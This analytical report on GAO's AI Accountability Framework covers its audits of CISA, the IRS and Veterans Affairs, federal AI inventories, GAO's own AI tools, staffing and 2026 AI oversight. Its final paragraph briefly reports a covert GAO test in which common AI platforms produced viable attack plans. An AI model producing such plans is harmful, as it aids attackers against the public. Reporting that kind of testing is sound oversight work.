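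GAO gave CISA its top rating for human supervision because CISA had considered how much human involvement was appropriate and had written procedures for it. At first, CISA staff reviewed by hand every submission that might contain personal information. There were too many, so CISA changed the rules and sent analysts only those with more than one type of personal information. GAO did not report what happened to submissions with only one type, where I would expect mistakes to go unnoticed.

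### The tool that was not AI

GAO had planned to audit the two cybersecurity tools in DHS's 2022 AI inventory. DHS's components had proposed 79 AI use cases for the inventory, and the department published 21. The second tool was Automated Scoring and Feedback, a predictive model that helps users judge how much to trust a threat report. In July 2023, about ten months into the audit, CISA staff told GAO that they had not developed it as AI and did not consider it AI.

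The DHS office that compiled the inventory had relied on the components for its accuracy. CISA engineers said they did not understand how to remove an entry, and the tool was still on the public list that November. GAO concluded that the mistake raised questions about the whole inventory. Other agencies' inventories also had problems. In December 2023, another GAO team had recommended that 15 agencies add missing information to theirs.

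The mistake is less clear-cut than GAO made it sound. The office that compiled the inventory said it had included the tool because it met the executive order's broad definition of AI. Wright told Federal News Network that the tool had a predictive modelling component but "certainly was not AI", and she did not explain how she distinguished the two. GAO's own framework describes AI more broadly than the legal definitions do, and its description includes old rule-based expert systems. Ariga had told AFCEA that GAO tried to avoid defining AI in the framework. That made the framework easier to apply to many kinds of software, but it was little help when GAO and DHS had to decide what belonged in the inventory.

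### Later uses

GAO has also brought the framework to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which uses one program to flag tax returns and a machine learning model to give each flagged return a risk score. Staff then audit the returns from the highest score down until they reach their planned workload. According to FedScoop, GAO found that parts of this process could skew audits towards certain demographic groups whose returns were not necessarily the riskiest, and pressed the IRS to follow the framework.

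GAO separately reviewed an IRS pilot that used AI to choose returns for research audits. FedScoop reported that the IRS had not finished documenting its models and could lose knowledge about them as a result. CISA had already lost knowledge in this way. It is unclear whether GAO used the framework as its standard in the IRS review.

GAO offered the framework to Veterans Affairs only as advice. Carol Harris told a House subcommittee in September 2025 that the department's AI use cases had risen from 40 in 2023 to 229 in 2024 (Harris, 2025, *Veterans Affairs*). Harris is a director in GAO's Information Technology and Cybersecurity team, so this was not STAA's work. She summarised the framework's four principles and said that using it could put the department in a better position to support its work with AI, but she did not rate any of the department's systems against the framework's practices.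 The 27 open recommendations she cited concerned the department's general management of IT and, in one case, its AI inventory.

### The limits of the framework

No agency has to follow the framework, so in the Homeland Security audit GAO supported it with executive orders, guidance from the measurement agency NIST and the department's own strategy. GAO had also tried to influence NIST's guidance. *Recent GAO AI Accountability Framework* (Mayo, 2021), an email from a GAO employee, drew NIST's attention to the framework while NIST was preparing its own, published in January 2023.

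One advantage of a voluntary framework is that it does not depend on who is president. As Harris noted, President Trump rescinded the previous administration's main executive order on AI in January 2025, but GAO could keep using the same 31 practices.

The framework does not specify an acceptable level of performance because, GAO says, this depends on how a system is used. In Practice 4.2, for example, GAO tells agencies to decide how much data drift and model drift they will accept, and tells auditors to judge whether that range is appropriate for the risks. Data drift happens when the data going into a system start to differ from the data the system learned from, and model drift happens when the relationship between inputs and predictions changes.

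This is reasonable, since a tool that recognises objects in images may need less frequent checks than one that detects phishing, where criminals keep changing their methods. But it leaves a lot to the auditor's judgement. So do the ratings in the Homeland Security audit. Two careful auditors could easily disagree about which rating applied, because an agency that had addressed "at least some" of the questions got "partially implemented", and one that had addressed "at least one" got "minimally implemented".

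Access to evidence is a more serious problem. Several procedures require training data, code or test results, and forum participants warned that vendors might refuse to share them for fear that someone would copy their products. Some training data, such as medical records, are also private. GAO said agencies should write access to data, models and parameters into their contracts. It cited Canada, whose government keeps the right to inspect and test proprietary software when an audit requires it.

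That is good advice, but it only works if agencies can get vendors to agree. In a 2026 report, GAO listed problems that officials at five agencies had with buying AI, including intellectual property rights and early testing. Even full access may not be enough, as forum participants said most AI systems are hard to analyse directly.

These problems are worse with general-purpose generative models. GAO finished its literature search in the summer of 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. The data practices suit a system that an agency builds itself or buys from a vendor willing to explain it. An agency that buys a chatbot usually cannot say what data the model was trained on, and GAO could not get those details from the companies in 2024. Such an agency would do badly on practices 2.1 and 2.2 however careful it was. The practices on goals, roles, human supervision and monitoring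 still apply, and an auditor could learn more from them.

In 2021 Ariga told AFCEA that feedback would lead to revisions of the framework, and Khakoo-Mausel said the next step was probably to adapt it to particular uses. GAO does not appear to have published or announced a new edition. It presented the same four principles to Congress in May 2023, and its *AI Strategy*, an August 2026 plan for its own use of AI, still links to the 2021 version. The plan requires GAO staff to review AI-generated content before using it in audit work, base it on sources they can verify, and disclose it. The framework GAO recommends to other agencies has nothing this specific about generated text.

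## What Congress was told about the record, and what later documents show

Taka Ariga gave Congress two statements on GAO's AI work. On 16 May 2023, he spoke to the Senate homeland security committee about the framework and the government's shortage of digital staff. On 30 January 2024, he gave a fuller account of GAO's record to the Committee on House Administration, which oversees the House's operations. He said GAO had issued nearly 50 products on AI, completed a "landmark" audit, started work on eight AI tools of its own, and expanded STAA from 49 to 156 people. Later documents support some of these claims better than others.

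### The 2023 statement to the Senate

Ariga drew the Senate statement from two GAO reports published in 2021, the framework and a report on a roundtable about digital skills. GAO held the roundtable that October with federal technology and data chiefs, academics and nonprofits. One participant's agency had more than 2,000 open posts that required digital skills. Others said that federal pay could not compete with the private sector, that hiring took too long, and that old technology kept agencies from making good use of their skilled staff.

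Participants in the roundtable also discussed a digital services academy, which would train civil servants much as the military academies train officers. National advisory groups had already proposed one. Participants thought a master's programme might suit agencies better than an undergraduate one, because agencies needed people who could lead projects. Ariga argued that agencies would struggle to manage AI responsibly without staff who knew how to build, buy or use it.

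That is a sound argument, but Ariga had little to tell senators about how the framework worked in practice, since GAO had not yet published an audit based on it. He did say that GAO planned to publish two audits then in progress, one on federal agencies' AI efforts in autumn 2023 and one on the Department of Homeland Security in early 2024. They appeared in December and February, about when he had said.

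### Nearly 50 products on AI

The count that GAO gave the House committee covers the whole agency and starts in 2018, a year before STAA existed. GAO did not break it down by team, but Ariga's statement names enough products to set a minimum for STAA:

- five technology assessments, three on health care and one each on forensic algorithms and natural hazards
- three Spotlights, on deepfakes, generative AI and digital twins (virtual models of people or objects)
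- the accountability framework

These nine make up nearly a fifth of the total. STAA's real share is probably higher, because Ariga named only some of the products and STAA also contributes to other teams' audits. Still, 11 of the 15 products GAO featured were in neither of STAA's usual formats, and five of those 11 were about the Defense Department. GAO also seems to have counted generously, since the featured products include a report on skill gaps in the Federal Aviation Administration's workforce.

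Ariga told the committee to expect two technology assessments and one audit on generative AI. By July 2025, GAO had published three assessments and an audit of how agencies were using the technology.

He also described work that would not appear in a count of GAO's reports. During 2023, GAO answered more than a dozen requests from Congress for help with AI bills, hearings and questions. Ariga had also worked with the New York State auditor's office, one of the few outside users of the framework GAO has named, as it put the framework into practice.

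### The "landmark" audit

GAO published the audit that Ariga singled out on 12 December 2023. GAO lists Kevin Walsh of the Information Technology and Cybersecurity team as the contact. The audit was not STAA's, although its contributors included Farahnaaz Khakoo-Mausel, who had explained the framework to AFCEA as an STAA assistant director. GAO measured agencies against one law, two executive orders and an OMB memorandum, not against the framework.

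Of the 23 civilian agencies GAO examined, 20 reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI for fiscal year 2022. Only about 200 of these were current. NASA and the Commerce Department reported the most uses. Examples included analysing camera and radar data to spot activity at the border and choosing specimens for planetary rovers to study.

Staff compared each inventory with the official instructions. Five agencies had supplied all the required information for every use case, and the other 15 had left information out or made mistakes. Some did not say what stage a project had reached. Two had listed tools they later decided were not AI.

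GAO also picked out 18 legal and policy requirements and checked whether agencies had met them. Ten of the 23 agencies had met all the requirements that applied to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. OMB had not yet issued the guidance on buying and using AI that a 2020 law required.

The audit can fairly be called "landmark" for its breadth, since it gave Congress a picture of AI across most of the civilian government and showed that the inventories behind that picture were unreliable. But GAO mostly checked paperwork and did not test whether any of the roughly 200 systems in use worked well or treated people fairly.

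GAO's public list, whose latest note is from August 2024, shows four of the 35 recommendations as implemented and 31 as open. That note came only eight months after the audit, and several agencies expected to finish that winter, so the count is weak evidence of what they did later. GAO also checked what agencies submitted and found that the 2023 inventories from Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs still had gaps.

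The four completed recommendations are weak evidence of GAO's influence:

| Agency | What GAO asked for | How it happened |
|---|---|---|
| OMB | A public roadmap for AI policy | President Biden's October 2023 executive order covered it before GAO published the audit |
| Office of Personnel Management | An inventory of programmes that rotate staff between federal jobs | The agency had begun collecting the data in June 2023 |
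| Office of Personnel Management | A report on using those programmes to spread AI expertise | The agency was already finalising it when GAO published |
| Transportation | A review of its authority over AI, and a plan for OMB | The department sent OMB its plan in April 2024 |

Only the Transportation Department's action looks like a clear response to the audit. GAO had sent OMB a draft before the executive order came out, but does not claim the draft led to the order. President Trump has since rescinded the order, which was the basis for one of the four successes.

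On the staffing problem that Ariga had described to the Senate, GAO recommended that the Office of Personnel Management create or update a federal job category for AI work. By May 2024, the office had estimated how many AI jobs the government had and forecast future numbers, but it had not yet changed the category.

Inventories have also remained a problem. According to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*, the Small Business Administration (SBA) published no AI inventory for 2021 to 2024. Its first, released in March 2026, listed seven use cases that officials said were not close to full implementation. The SBA was among the 23 agencies in the December 2023 audit, but GAO made no recommendation to it then. It may have been one of the three agencies that told GAO they had no uses for AI.

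Meanwhile, agencies have had more rules to follow. In a September 2025 report, also from Walsh's team, GAO identified 94 federal requirements related to AI.

### The lab's own AI tools

Ariga told the House committee that the Innovation Lab was "prototyping eight AI projects". In fact, six were prototypes, and the lab was only exploring the concept for the other two. This is how the eight appeared in GAO's table that January and on GAO's public list in March 2026:

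| Purpose of the tool | January 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sort public comments and other text by theme | Late-stage prototype | Operational |
| Summarise laws that require GAO to do a study | Late-stage prototype | Operational |
| Copyedit drafts in GAO's style | Late-stage prototype | Not listed |
| Answer questions about GAO's published work | Early-stage prototype | Not listed separately |
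| Summarise written answers in the staff survey | Early-stage prototype | Operational |
| Match GAO's work to what members of Congress care about | Early-stage prototype | Early-stage prototype |
| Help auditors with extended reality glasses | Concept | Not listed |
| Sort IT help requests and answer policy questions | Concept | Concept |

GAO therefore put three of the eight into operation in a little over two years. It also had two newer tools running. One turns documents such as PDFs into tables for computer analysis, and the other searches the Federal Audit Clearinghouse, which collects audits of organisations that spend federal grants. These look useful to auditors, but GAO still describes the benefits of all five tools as "potential", and its list has no figures for how many people use them or how much time they save.

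GAO has moved slowest on the technology that most interested Congress. In January 2024 it said it had recently begun deploying a large language model, supplemented with its own information and security controls. In March 2026 it still listed its generative AI tool for staff as a late-stage prototype. This lends some support to Graves's 2021 complaint that GAO's cautious culture did not suit the lab. GAO also has good reason to be cautious, because an invented fact in a published audit would do it a lot of damage.

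The lab has also moved away from its original aim of finding improper payments. GAO does not describe any of the ten tools on the 2026 list as serving that purpose. The closest is the clearinghouse tool, which is meant to predict areas of risk. In March 2025, GAO listed the lab's products as AI tools for internal use and the accountability framework, a guidance document.

In its August 2026 strategy, GAO rated five areas of its own AI work and gave none of them the top grade, "advanced". It rated governance, project selection, workforce and monitoring as "developing", and data and infrastructure as "foundational", the lowest grade. GAO had not yet built a process for tracking the costs and benefits of its AI tools.

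GAO also had not yet created an agency-wide system for recording where the data in its AI tools came from, though it had faulted CISA for not documenting its data sources. The comparison is imperfect because individual GAO projects may have kept good records. But Ariga had told Congress that all the lab's projects were following the framework's principles. The strategy also commits GAO to meeting the standards it applies to others, and outsiders cannot yet tell how well it does so.

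Under the strategy, the lab tests ideas in a separate, secure space, but a technology board decides which tools GAO adopts. An AI Council reviews the ideas and advises the board. The lab's director sits on the council, but the chief technology officer and chief scientist chair it.

### Staff and money

Ariga's best-supported claim is that STAA grew from 49 staff in 2019 to 156 in September 2023. That exceeded the 140 Persons had aimed for in 2019. In March 2025 GAO projected 175 staff for that year, including people with expertise in microbiology, materials chemistry and aerospace engineering. The total is therefore a poor guide to how many could audit an AI system. The lab had 15 staff.

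Ariga had left GAO in 2024. In 2025, House appropriators tried to cut GAO's funding for the following fiscal year nearly in half, but Congress kept the appropriation at $811.9 million, the same as the year before.

Even a flat budget meant fewer staff at GAO because its costs were rising. In *Fiscal Year 2027*, the acting Comptroller General, Williams Brown (2026), told House appropriators in March that the agency had been absorbing higher pay, health insurance and other costs since 2024. GAO requested $860 million for 2027, an increase of 5.9 per cent, but even that would support only 3,210 full-time staff across the agency, 10.2 per cent fewer than at the end of fiscal year 2024.

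Williams Brown gave no staffing figure for STAA, so it is unclear whether the team reached 175 or has shrunk with the rest of GAO. The team may have been partly protected from cuts, since emerging science and technology was one of five priorities for 2027. Williams Brown also wanted AI to help a smaller workforce finish audits faster, which makes the slow progress of the staff's generative AI tool more of a problem.

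### AI oversight in 2026

STAA was one of several GAO teams working on AI in 2026. In March, a GAO report called on OMB to fill gaps in its guidance on AI and privacy, and listed Marisol Cruz Cain as the contact. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), published in April, lists contacts from both the contracting team and STAA.

For the April report, GAO studied 13 AI purchases by the Defense Department, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration. In some cases the agency sought an AI product, and in others a company made an unsolicited offer. Officials said they had trouble understanding the costs and finding technical experts to evaluate companies' proposals. The staff shortage that Ariga described in 2023 was now affecting what agencies bought.

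OMB wanted agencies to share what they learned from these purchases, such as useful contract terms on data rights and testing. None of the four agencies was collecting these lessons systematically, including the General Services Administration, which manages the website for sharing them. GAO recommended that all four change their policies, and they agreed. This modest change could help with the access problems auditors face, because an agency that knows which contract terms worked elsewhere has a better chance of getting test results and data from its own vendor.

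The Defense Department has been less responsive to GAO's recommendations. It did carry out an earlier one to review its AI strategy regularly, issuing guidance in March 2024 that set up an annual review, which GAO accepted. But it only partly agreed with a December 2023 recommendation to set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce. The department planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 and said it needed more money to finish. As of September 2025, GAO had received no further update.

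GAO reported on the department again on 14 October 2026, after a Senate committee asked it to review how the military was carrying out its policy on responsible AI. The department reported 378 AI use cases as of February. In January it had adopted a strategy that prioritized speed and called for AI models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. GAO also noted that the office in charge of AI had stopped reporting directly to the Deputy Secretary in August 2025 and now reported to the research and engineering chief.

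That office had trouble doing its job. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that as of February it had filled only three of its ten authorised posts for responsible AI. GAO recommended that the office address the staffing problem and set clear roles and a meeting schedule for the forum where officials discuss responsible AI.

GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on similar AI problems, which is about as far as GAO can go when an agency does not act. In doing so, GAO acknowledged that repeating the advice had not been enough.

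In November, GAO reported that its undercover staff had used common AI platforms to create viable attack plans. Walsh presented the work, and two days later GAO published the cybersecurity assessment that his team had produced with STAA. The covert test gave GAO its own evidence about commercial AI, whereas its generative AI assessments had depended on what companies chose to disclose. GAO still had no power to make the companies change anything.
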